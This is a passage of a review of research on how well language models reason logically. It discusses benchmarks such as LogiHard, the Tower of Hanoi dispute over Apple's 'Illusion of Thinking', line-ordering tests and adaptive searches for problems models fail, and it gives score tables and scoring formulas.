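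Results from a test with computer-checked answers give reason to suspect LogiEval's syllogism questions. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) generated arguments from sentences with "every", "some", "no" and "only", and used a solver to confirm which of six conclusions followed. OpenAI's o3 chose correctly 98.8% of the time, and Qwen3-32B about 96%. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 57% on LogiEval's syllogisms. Examination questions use more varied language, which could explain part of the difference, but these results make it unlikely that the models are generally unable to handle syllogisms.

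### Checking every option

Most multiple-choice questions have one right answer, so a model can stop when it finds it. In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) rewrote such questions so that a model must judge every option. Their method, LogiHard, relabels the original options as statements and writes new options that combine them.

Suppose Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Cal, and the original question asks which statement is true:

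- I. Cal is in front of Bob.
- II. Amy is in front of Cal.
- III. Bob is in front of Amy.
- IV. Cal is in front of Amy.

The answer is II. The new question asks the model to select every correct option from a list such as this:

- A. II or III is true.
- B. II is not true.
- C. Only I is true.
- D. Neither I nor IV is true.
- E. None of the statements is true.

The right answer is now A and D. A program can work this out from the original answer, so nobody has to write a new key. A model that has memorised "II" still has to evaluate the combinations.

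Liu and colleagues tested twelve models and reported that accuracy fell by 31% to 56%, but the scores they list show drops of 26 to 56 percentage points, averaging 37. The table shows six of the models. Its last column is our estimate of how many points of each drop come from the lower chance of guessing correctly.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Combined options | Drop | Due to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
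| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 31.7% | 25.8 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 26.7% | 30.1 points | 13 points |
| GLM-5 | 69.7% | 38.3% | 31.4 points | 9 points |
| o3 | 62.8% | 25.0% | 37.8 points | 11 points |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 51.7% | 5.0% | 46.7 points | 14 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.7% | 16.7% | 56.1 points | 8 points |

With four options and one right answer, a random guess succeeds 25% of the time. With five options and any number of right answers, there are 2<sup>5</sup> − 1 = 31 possible selections, so a random guess succeeds 3.2% of the time. With six options it succeeds 1.6% of the time. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate g. Then

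accuracy = k + (1 − k)g.

The twelve models averaged 62.5% on ordinary questions, which gives k = 50% when g = 25%. Lowering g to 3.2% would reduce their average to 51.6%. The lower chance of guessing correctly therefore explains about 11 points of the average 37-point drop, or about 30%.

The scoring rule explains some of the rest, because an answer counts only if the model judges every option correctly. A model that judges each of five options correctly 76% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right on 25% of questions, which is the average score on the combined options.

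Each model also answered different questions in the ordinary and combined forms. An adaptive procedure chose up to 60 of each kind for each model, so the drop does not compare two versions of the same problem. Thirty people answered the same 30 questions in both forms and scored 84% on the ordinary form and 79.5% on the combined form, though seeing each question twice may have helped them.

### Missed options and disputed keys

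Liu and colleagues found that accuracy was 31.2% when one of the combined options was correct and 12.4% when several were. In 58.3% of responses, the model stopped after selecting one or two correct options, even though it had identified others in its reasoning. The researchers call this "early exit" and attribute it to training on questions with a single answer.

In one convincing example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out which day it was from a set of driving restrictions. It found the day, wrote that options B, D and E were all true, and then answered only B.

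Another example is less convincing. A scholar argues that smoking and drinking may not shorten life, because groups that avoid both die younger. The official answer to which statements best challenge this argument is statement II, that these groups have very poor diets. But statement III, that smoking and drinking are major causes of deadly cancers, also challenges it. The automatic key counts III as false because it was not the single best answer, and therefore counts "neither III nor IV" as correct. Claude left that option out and lost the mark, although the team accepts in its own commentary that III challenges the argument. LogiHard's keys are sound only if the three rejected options were actually false, and that isn't guaranteed when candidates are told to choose the best answer.

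Rabern and colleagues also asked models to select every conclusion that follows, but found the opposite mistake. Of 980 wrong answers, 58.4% included the correct option along with others that did not follow. Each question was built around one valid conclusion, so models had little opportunity to miss a second. Here o3 scored 98.8%, compared with 25% on LogiHard's combined options, so it can check six options carefully. Its difficulty with LogiHard must come from something more particular to that test, such as several correct options, combined statements or doubtful keys.

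### Faulty deduction or a missing fact?

On true-or-false tests, a model that favours one answer can look better than it is. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026) contains 40,886 true-or-false questions about dynamical systems, which change over time according to set rules. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.2% of the questions correctly, but it answered "true" to only 21.6% of them, when 49.5% were true.

Thomas therefore scored models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a model's answers follow the key:

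MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and TN are the numbers of correct "true" and "false" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of incorrect ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and −1 means that every answer is wrong. On one group of 68 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 15 correct and 5 incorrect "true" answers, and 32 correct and 16 incorrect "false" answers. Its MCC was

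(15 × 32 − 5 × 16) / √(20 × 31 × 37 × 48) = 0.38.

Ten models averaged an MCC of only 0.05 on the 68 questions that require numerical facts the prompt does not supply, and 0.52 on 1,758 questions that ask what follows from stated premises. One of the 68 asks whether a particular electronic circuit behaves chaotically when a parameter is 15.6. A model that doesn't know the value at which chaos begins will fail however well it reasons, so the gap between the two scores mostly reflects the difference between recalling facts and drawing conclusions from them.

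Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.38 on the factual questions, well above chance, although Thomas describes even frontier models' results on them as near-random. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.17. Thomas takes this as evidence that it had learned reliably wrong rules, but with 68 questions, a model answering at random would score at least that far from zero about 15% of the time.

The prompt allowed only TRUE or FALSE as an answer, and most models had a limit of 16 tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought. Even the 0.52 is therefore weak evidence of how well these models deduce when they can write out their steps.

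### Translating a sentence and deriving what follows

A model can also reach a wrong conclusion by misreading a sentence, such as taking "only cooks are drivers" to mean "all cooks are drivers", even if every later step is valid. Rabern and colleagues tested three skills separately.

- **Translation:** write a sentence as a logical formula. "All cooks are drivers" becomes ∀x(Cx → Dx), which states that anything that is a cook is a driver.
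- **Validity:** choose which conclusions must follow from the premises.
- **Countermodels:** show that an argument fails by describing a case where its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Take the argument "All cooks are drivers; Amy is a driver; so Amy is a cook". A case in which Bob is a cook and a driver, while Amy only drives, shows that it fails.

The table gives scores on the English version, with countermodels set in symbols.

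| Model | Translation | Validity | Countermodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 85% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 94% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 94% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 97% | 89% |
| o3 | 94% | 99% | 99% |

The first three models could usually tell which conclusions followed, but they could rarely construct a countermodel, a case that proves an argument invalid. Of the wrong countermodels, 72.9% were complete and well formed but failed to refute the argument, usually because they made a premise false, so formatting errors were not the main reason. The two reasoning models had no such gap, and o3's weakest skill was translation. Replacing ordinary words with nonsense, as in "all raths are uffish", made almost no difference, so the models were not relying on what they knew about the world.

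Translation and deduction can also improve separately. Training a small Llama model on 100,000 translations raised its translation score from 8.3% to 95.0%, but raised its validity score only from 36.7% to 39.7%.

Bao and colleagues separated translating rules from applying them by giving the deduction to a solver. The model translated each set of rules into a program, and the solver applied the well-founded reading. On 44 rule sets, accuracy rose from 59% to 95% for Qwen2.5-Coder, from 62% to 89% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 49% to 74% for Llama 3. These models had more trouble applying the rules than translating them.

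Awkward sentences can make deduction harder. *DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) joins unrelated everyday sentences with "if", "and" and "or", so that common sense doesn't help. GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.2% on these questions and 39.1% on questions written in symbols. Guessing would score 25%. People screened for skill in logic scored 86.7% on a sample of 60 questions.

To discount guesses, Chung and colleagues asked each question four times with the options in rotated positions. A question's score is

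(c / 4) × (1 + Σ p log<sub>4</sub> p),

where c is the number of correct answers and p is the share of the four answers that went to each option. The second factor falls to zero when the answers are spread evenly. A model that is right twice and picks two different wrong options scores 0.125, instead of the 0.5 that ordinary accuracy would give. The strongest model they tested, o1-preview, had an ordinary accuracy of 51% on 40 questions, but it dates from 2024 and they did not test its successors.

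### Which errors recur?

None of these studies tested the same models on all five kinds of problem, and the chance of guessing correctly ranges from under 2% to 50%. So their scores don't show how the operations rank in difficulty, but they do show which errors more than one group has found.

Sensitivity to the order of premises is the best-supported source of error. Tests in 2024 and 2026 found similar results, although in the newer test the problem had almost disappeared from the two strongest models. More than one study has also found trouble with negation. On LogiHard's hardest questions, accuracy was 52.1% for options such as "only II" and 33.4% for options such as "neither III nor IV". Both figures are oddly high compared with the models' overall scores, so their order is more informative than their size. However, Golikov and colleagues' "not not" rewrites had little effect on performance,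 probably because a model can cancel two negatives without deciding what to do about missing information.

The evidence that models are particularly weak on syllogisms comes from LogiEval, and the evidence that they stop before selecting every correct option comes from LogiHard. The two papers are not independent, because they share a lead author and LogiHard's questions come from a collection that matches LogiEval's in size and types of examination. A faulty answer key in that collection could therefore produce errors in both.

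## What happens as the same kind of problem gets larger?

A model that applies a rule correctly to three people may not apply it correctly to a thousand. To test this, researchers usually write a program that generates new problems of any size and checks the answers. The results are easy to misread, partly because a larger problem often takes more steps to write out, and the model can make a mistake at each step.

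### How one slip in a thousand adds up

In the Tower of Hanoi, only one disk can be moved at a time. To solve it with n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solutions take 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves with one to four disks, and 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves with n disks.

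As in any long task, small error rates compound. If a model knows this method perfectly but makes each move correctly only with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of success = p<sup>2<sup>n</sup> − 1</sup>.

| Disks | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
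| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

Adding one disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at one size will succeed about 81% of the time with one more disk, 66% with two more, and 3% with five more. The score falls this far even though the model's method and its accuracy on each move stay the same.

A collapse in the score is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped reasoning. The position of the first mistake is more informative, because if the error rate per move is constant, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves in any puzzle long enough to contain it.

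### Four puzzles of growing size

The best-known test of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025), uses four puzzles.

| Puzzle | Task | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | Disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers in a row with one gap, without moving any backward | Checkers |
| River Crossing | Row actors and their agents across a river; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too | Actor–agent pairs |
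| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Blocks |

The team compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without long reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens, and a program checked every move.

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the largest, both scored zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

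Two other findings drew as much attention as the collapse. Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but wrote less near the size where they began to fail, even though most attempts were far below the token limit. The models also failed at about the same sizes when the prompt included a step-by-step algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

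The positions of the first errors suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on each move depended on the size of the puzzle. With eight disks, its first error typically came around move 40. At that error rate, it would have had roughly a 50% chance of getting through the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle, but it solved that puzzle nearly every time. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

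### Output limits and impossible crossings

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) appeared in reply, arguing that the results reflected the test's design rather than the models' reasoning. Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.

The first objection was that longer solutions exceed the token limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes some 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disk solution takes some 82,000, which is over the limit. An early draft of the reply assumed that models had to rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, so it estimated that they would reach the limit at six or seven disks, close to where their accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. An eight-disk solution needs only about 2,600 tokens by the corrected estimate, so the limit can't explain a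 collapse there.

Lawsen then proposed that models choose to stop early, and quoted one that cut a list short "to avoid making this too long". That would explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move near the start of one.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy on a small number of trials. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory, but the result fits the Apple team's finding that supplying the algorithm makes no difference. The models could already produce the method and had trouble carrying it out step by step. The two sides disagree about whether carrying it out counts as reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues set out to measure, among other things, whether models follow logical steps reliably, and letting a model use a program would hide that. Lawsen holds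 that a test requiring hundreds of moves can't distinguish a failure to reason from a failure to write out a long answer.

The second objection was decisive because the River Crossing test used a three-seat boat for all the larger puzzles, which makes them impossible to solve with six or more pairs. The original paper had scored models as failing these impossible puzzles. Lawsen also noted a smaller mismatch in Blocks World, where the prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find, but the checker accepted any valid one.

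### What survived the dispute

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They noted that most models had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 crossings.

They also reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0, where it always picks its most likely token, to test whether unlucky sampling had caused the failures. It did slightly worse. It had solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles under normal sampling, but its accuracy at that size collapsed at temperature 0. Random sampling was therefore not the main cause. Errors could still have compounded, since the most likely token can still lead to a wrong move.

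Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, with ten trials at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. Each reply could be short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This rules out output length as an explanation, but errors could still compound, because solving eight disks takes 255 correct moves in a row. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth endlessly.

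The result reversed on solvable River Crossing puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. This takes 197 crossings, but the routine is simple: two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and this repeats, with every actor staying beside their own agent. The hardest case was five pairs in a three-seat boat, which takes far fewer crossings but has no such routine. The model also had little trouble with two-seat boats. Most of the models Apple tested had failed the three-pair puzzle with a boat of that size, so their early collapse was probably a weakness of particular models.

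A narrower version of the original claim still holds. Reasoning models of mid-2025 had a correct method for solving the Tower of Hanoi but made mistakes at about eight disks when they wrote out the moves, even with plenty of room to write. The ten current models in SpaceAct all solved a four-disk version with an extra rule, but four disks are too few to show whether the limit has moved.

### Do models give up on large problems?

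Findings on the fall in effort are mixed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also saw it, with Gemini's replies becoming shorter once the puzzles were too hard for it to solve. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in a broader test of 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty.

| Level | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 tokens | Kimi K2 accuracy | Kimi K2 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
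| Trivial | 83.8% | 4,154 | 77.1% | 10,602 |
| Easy for people | 69.5% | 10,180 | 56.2% | 29,714 |
| Normal for people | 58.1% | 17,274 | 41.0% | 43,751 |
| Hard for people | 5.7% | 19,862 | 1.0% | 61,307 |

The average number of tokens rose at every level for all four models in the test, while accuracy fell almost to zero. An average over 21 puzzles could hide a drop in token use on some of them, but the results show that a model can fail at a large puzzle without using fewer tokens than it did on smaller ones.

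The decline in accuracy itself is common. Berdoz and colleagues cite ZebraLogic, a 2025 benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, in which a solver uses clues to work out, for example, who lives in which house and keeps which pet. The ZebraLogic paper describes a "curse of complexity," in which accuracy falls as the number of constraints grows.

### A line of 1,024 people

These puzzles test whether a model can write a long solution. Jiang and Zhai removed that requirement in their October 2026 ordering test, where the question grows but the answer is always "yes" or "no".

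The generator draws n first names from a pool of about 2,500 and arranges them in a line in random order. It writes n − 1 statements, one for each pair of neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". Then it shuffles the statements and lists the names in a separate random order. The question is whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. Half of the correct answers are "yes".

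Each problem has two versions with the same answer. The original uses only "in front of", and the rewrite rephrases some of the statements with "behind" and shuffles everything again. The study used 200 pairs at each of nine sizes, doubling from 4 people to 1,024. The six models had to answer without writing out any steps. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini ran at minimal reasoning effort, and the two Qwen models ran with reasoning turned off.

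| Model | Original, 4 people | Original, 8 people | Original, 128 people | Original, 1,024 people | Both wordings right, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 100% | 94.0% | 77.5% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5 | 96.5% | 99.5% | 97.5% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 93.5% | 78.0% | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5% | 87.5% | 69.0% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.0% | 75.5% | 67.0% | 61.5% | 54.6% |
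| Qwen3.5-9B | 67.0% | 58.5% | 55.0% | 50.5% | 33.2% |

Guessing would score 50% on the original problems. The two strongest models scored at least 94% with up to 128 people in the line, while GPT-5-mini's score had already fallen 18 points with eight people.

As the number of people in the problems grew, robust correctness, the share of problems solved in both wordings, fell faster than accuracy. GPT-4.1 solved both wordings of 97.0% of problems with four people but only 56.8% with 1,024 people, although it still solved 77.5% of the originals at that size. GPT-5-mini's average scores on the two wordings were close because the 278 problems it solved only in the original wording were roughly offset by the 314 it solved only in the rewrite.

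### How much of this is random?

Jiang and Zhai measured random error by sending the same prompt twice. GPT-4.1 repeated its answer 96.4% of the time when the prompt was identical and 87.9% of the time when it was rewritten, so random error explains only about 30% of the answer changes seen after a rewrite.

On lines of up to 256 people, GPT-5-mini, the weaker model, gave the same answer 78.9% of the time when the prompt was repeated exactly and 68.5% of the time when it was rewritten. About two thirds of its changed answers were therefore noise that would have occurred without the rewrite. The stronger model's inconsistency was mostly brittleness, meaning that rewriting the prompt caused most of the changes.

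### A shortcut through the line

A model that fails on a line of 1,024 people did not need to follow all 1,023 comparisons to answer correctly. Each person in the middle of the line appears in two statements, and the people at the ends appear in one. If Amy's only statement puts her in front of Bob, she must be at the very front, and therefore in front of everyone else. The model can answer by finding that one statement among the 1,023.

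Lengthening the line therefore tests how well a model handles more text, not how many inferences it can chain together. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this limit. The models' mistakes still count as failures, because one relevant sentence settles the answer.

An earlier version of the generator had a worse shortcut. The generator listed the names in the same order as the line, so a model could find the answer from the list alone. After training on those problems, Qwen3.5-9B scored at least 99% at every size up to 2,048. When the researchers shuffled the list, its average fell to 62.3% on the originals and 66.1% on the rewrites. Qwen3.5-27B, which had no such training, also used the shortcut, scoring 90.5% with the ordered list and 77.3% with a shuffled one.

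### Left, right and vorpward

The generator can word the same problem differently. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original questions from 93.1% to 70.9% but raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 81.4% to 86.2%. GPT-4.1 became biased toward "yes" with the new wording, giving that answer to 78% of the original left–right questions, although it was correct for only half of them.

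Across the study's 31 pairs of words, a single model's results differed by up to 27 points. Qwen3.5-27B handled some invented words well, scoring 87.1% on questions about who is "more zorbic". But accuracy on the rewrites was only 54.6% with the invented directions "vorpward" and "morpward", even though the prompt explained that one is the converse of the other.

In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had more trouble with the converse relation than with a new order. Shuffling the statements again changed their accuracy by at most 1.4 points, while turning every statement around to use the converse relation lowered it by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. This doesn't contradict the evidence that order matters, because the original statements were already shuffled and none of the versions followed the order of a proof.

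Negation was even harder for some models. When "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is not in front of Amy", Qwen3.5-27B's two answers agreed on 60.2% of pairs, compared with 75.2% when the rewrite used "behind". GPT-5's agreement fell only from 92.9% to 90.0%.

### What reasoning adds

All the scores so far come from models that had to answer immediately. Jiang and Zhai also gave GPT-5.4 the same problems at four levels of reasoning effort, plus a set with lines of 2,048 people.

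| Reasoning effort | Original, 4–1,024 people | Rewrite, 4–1,024 people | Original, 2,048 people | Rewrite, 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 64.5% | 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94.0% | 65.0% |

Medium or high reasoning effort almost eliminated errors on problems with up to 1,024 people. Most of the failures in the six-model test therefore came from models answering without working through the problem, and are little evidence of what a reasoning model can do.

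At high effort, the fall to 65.0% at 2,048 people could come from the greater length, the scattering of the turned-around statements, or both. In the smaller problems of this test, those statements all came from one stretch of the line, towards the back. In the largest ones, the generator scattered them at random, which makes the task harder. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 82.6% on the smaller rewrites when the statements came from one stretch and 74.9% when they were scattered. The near-perfect scores on smaller rewrites were measured with the easier arrangement.

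The originals contain no turned-around statements, so scattering can't have affected them. The drop to 94.0% on the originals is therefore the better estimate of the effect of the extra length.

At the low effort setting, the model also reasoned less on the largest problems, somewhat as models did in the Apple puzzles. It wrote an average of 1,545 tokens of reasoning on the smaller rewrites but only 910 on those with 2,048 people, where its accuracy was close to chance. At the high effort setting, it wrote 16,641 tokens on the same problems and still got 35% of them wrong.

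When Qwen3.5-27B could reason, it failed in a different way, almost always by running out of tokens. Of the problems it finished within its budget of 24,000 tokens, it got 100% of the originals and 99.6% of the rewrites right. The unfinished problems brought its overall scores down to 87.0% on the originals and 79.1% on the rewrites. A tester who saw only the overall scores would mistake a tight token budget for faulty reasoning.

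### Training on shorter lines

Jiang and Zhai tested whether two kinds of training could teach Qwen3.5-9B this simple rule. They kept "in front of" and "behind" out of the training data to see whether the skill would carry over to those terms.

The first kind of training showed the model correct answers to questions about other relations, such as order of arrival and seniority. The model reached 100% on those relations, but its invariance on "in front of" and "behind", which it had not practised, hardly changed. It was 57.3% before training and between 56.6% and 58.3% afterwards.

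The second kind was reinforcement learning. The model gave four answers to each prompt, and the training made the rewarded answers more likely. This time the skill carried over. In the better of two runs, accuracy on the originals rose from 55.6% to 81.2%, about the level of the untrained model with three times as many parameters, and invariance rose to 73.3%. In the other run, invariance reached 67.3%.

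The researchers had also added a bonus for giving the same answer to different wordings, but it had no effect. The method compares each answer only with the other answers to the same prompt. There are only two possible answers, and the correct one always earns more. The method rescales the rewards, so how much more it earns doesn't matter. In the better run, the four answers to a prompt differed in only 28 of the 600 training steps, and all the improvement came from those steps.

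The gains faded on long lines. The training problems had 16 to 128 people. With 256 or more people, the trained model's chance-corrected invariance was below zero, meaning its paired answers agreed less often than expected from its tendency to favour one answer.

Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026), in *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, found a similar limit in a small network that only solves puzzles. One of their puzzles is Snowflake Sudoku, made of hexagons with six cells each. After training on puzzles of four to six hexagons, the network solved 99.3% of those with seven but only 50.0% of those with ten. A second network, trained on puzzles of six to eight hexagons, solved 98.9% of those with ten. It also had more training puzzles (2,000 instead of 1,308), but the comparison suggests that the sizes in the training data strongly affect how well a learned method extends to larger puzzles.

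### Larger is not always harder

Larger problems are not always harder, although tests of this kind usually treat size as a measure of difficulty. In River Crossing, 100 pairs with a four-seat boat were easier than five pairs with a three-seat boat. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how size relates to difficulty in *NOLLI*, which covers 15 types of puzzle, including Sudoku, Minesweeper and ciphers, in English and Korean.

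They defined difficulty by solve rate instead of size. For each of the 15 puzzle types, they adjusted the generator until a reference model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved about 75% of the easy puzzles, 50% of the medium ones and 25% of the hard ones, give or take 10 percentage points. In 7 of the types, the hard puzzles were no larger than the easy ones.

The difficulty ranking mostly held for models other than Gemini 3 Flash, so it does not seem to reflect only that model's quirks. Choi and colleagues tested 15 models and set aside three that solved almost nothing. For the other 12, accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard in 85% of model-task combinations.

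A curve of accuracy against size therefore applies only to one puzzle and one way of generating its instances. It can show where a model starts to fail on that puzzle, but reliability up to size eight on one puzzle can't be compared with reliability up to size 100 on another.

### How quickly a limit can move

Even within one family, a measured limit can go out of date in months. Davis and colleagues compared their small network with language models in April 2026 and again in October. In April, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 attempted 200 puzzles of each of three kinds and solved none. In October, three newer models attempted 50 of each.

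| Puzzle | All three April models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme: very hard 9 × 9 Sudoku | 0% | 54% | 68% | 44% |
| Maze-Hard: 30 × 30 mazes with a shortest path of at least 110 steps | 0% | 26% | 26% | 12% |
| Snowflake Sudoku (different puzzles in April and October) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

The April and October Snowflake results can't be compared, because the team changed its puzzle generator between the tests. The April puzzles used one fixed layout for each size, and some had extra cells filled in. Each October puzzle had its own layout and no unnecessary clues.

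The April and October tests both drew puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme and Maze-Hard, and the gains on these benchmarks are far too large to be chance. The April results are suspiciously uniform, though, because three models from different companies failed all 600 of their puzzles, including Snowflake puzzles with extra help. A low effort setting, a tight token limit or a strict answer format could have contributed. The October models ran at high effort with up to 100,000 tokens, so part of the improvement may come from the settings.

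Many of the October failures also had causes other than wrong deductions. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 23 of the Sudoku puzzles, and on 14 of those it reached the token limit without answering. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 28, and 11 of those ended in a technical error at the service that ran the model. On the mazes, 16 to 18 of each model's 50 answers had a malformed grid, almost always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. In those cases, the model may have found the shortest path and then miscopied the maze. Another 14 to 21 answers per model got the problem itself wrong, tracing a path that reached the goal but was longer than necessary.

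## How can a test search for the problems that a model fails?

Making problems larger tests only the effect of size. A model's failures can also depend on a problem's numbers, wording or topic, or on some combination of these, and no tester can try every combination. In an adaptive test, the model's earlier answers determine which problem it gets next.

### Why random samples miss rare failures

The template about the cook allows 2,096 combinations of numbers. Suppose a model fails ten of them. A tester who draws 50 at random, as many as GSM-Symbolic used for each template, has a 79% chance of drawing none of the ten. In a very large family where the model fails a share f of the versions, n random draws miss every failure with probability

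(1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

| Share of versions the model fails | Chance that 50 random versions include no failure | Versions needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2,995 |

A random sample is still the right way to estimate how often a model fails. It is a slow way to find out where.

A search can do better than random sampling only if a model that fails one version of a problem is more likely to fail similar versions. If a model that miscalculates at 13 items a minute also tends to miscalculate at 14, a tester who finds one failure can look for the next among similar versions. If failures were scattered at random, earlier answers would not help the tester choose which version to try next.

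### A policy for choosing the next problem

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, define an adaptive test in terms of its history. After t problems, the history H<sub>t</sub> lists every problem so far and whether the model failed it. A policy π is a rule that turns this history into a probability for each possible next problem, and the test draws the next problem accordingly:

x<sub>t+1</sub> ~ π(· | H<sub>t</sub>).

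Random sampling is the special case in which the policy ignores the history.

The definition leaves open what the policy should aim for. The same team distinguishes a failure case, which is one problem the model gets wrong, from a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern that explains many such problems. A policy that only counted failure cases could find a single weak spot and spend its whole budget on near-copies of one question. The team therefore suggests a score that limits the credit for each mode:

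U = Σ min(n<sub>k</sub>, m),

where n<sub>k</sub> is the number of failure cases found for mode k and m is the limit. With a limit of five, a policy that finds 40 failures of one kind scores 5. A policy that finds four failures of each of six kinds scores 24, although it found fewer failures in total. Nobody can maximise this score directly, because the modes are unknown until the search is over, so practical methods only approximate it.

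### A difficulty score for versions of one problem

Logic-preserving difficulty scaling (LPDS), which Mondorf and colleagues published in May 2026, searches a symbolic template for the versions that a given model is most likely to get wrong. The template's formula makes answers easy to check, but correctness alone can't guide the search when the model has answered every version so far correctly. LPDS therefore needs a score that can distinguish between correct answers.

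The score compares the model's written solution with up to 200 correct solutions by the same model to other versions of the template. A solution that differs greatly from all of them is a warning sign, even if its answer is correct. Mondorf and colleagues measured this difference in two ways.

**Levenshtein distance** is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. The team divides it by the length of the longer text. For example, "120 / 6 = 20" and "60 / 5 = 12" differ in three of their five tokens, so their distance is 0.6. Both steps are correct despite this difference, so the team uses the distance to the closest correct solution.

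**Mahalanobis distance** uses the model's internal state instead of its words. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The team averages these lists over the whole solution, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, to get a single list h. The distance is

D = (h − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (h − μ),

where μ is the average of h over the correct solutions and Σ describes how their values vary together. If h were a single number, D would be the square of its distance from the average in standard deviations. With an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a solution at 16 would score (6/2)<sup>2</sup> = 9.

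To test whether these distances predict errors, the team had Llama 3.1 8B solve 1,000 versions of each of 300 templates. They measured how well the distances did this by AUC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right answer to another version of the same template. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | School mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
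| Mahalanobis distance | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Levenshtein distance | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Model's certainty about its next token | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The model's own certainty was barely better than guessing. The distances rank about three in four pairs correctly, which is too unreliable to judge a single answer but good enough to guide a search.

### Searching the template

LPDS uses beam search, which keeps a small set of promising candidates and improves them in rounds.

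1. Start from one version of the problem, such as Claire and her 120 shrimps.
2. Change one blank at a time to each of its other allowed values, and add some versions drawn at random.
3. Score these candidates cheaply from the text of the problem, without asking the model to solve them. Keep 16, including a few random ones in case the cheap score is misleading.
4. Have the model solve those 16, and measure how far each solution lies from the correct ones.
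5. Keep the 16 versions with the largest distances. Expand each of them in the same way in the next round.

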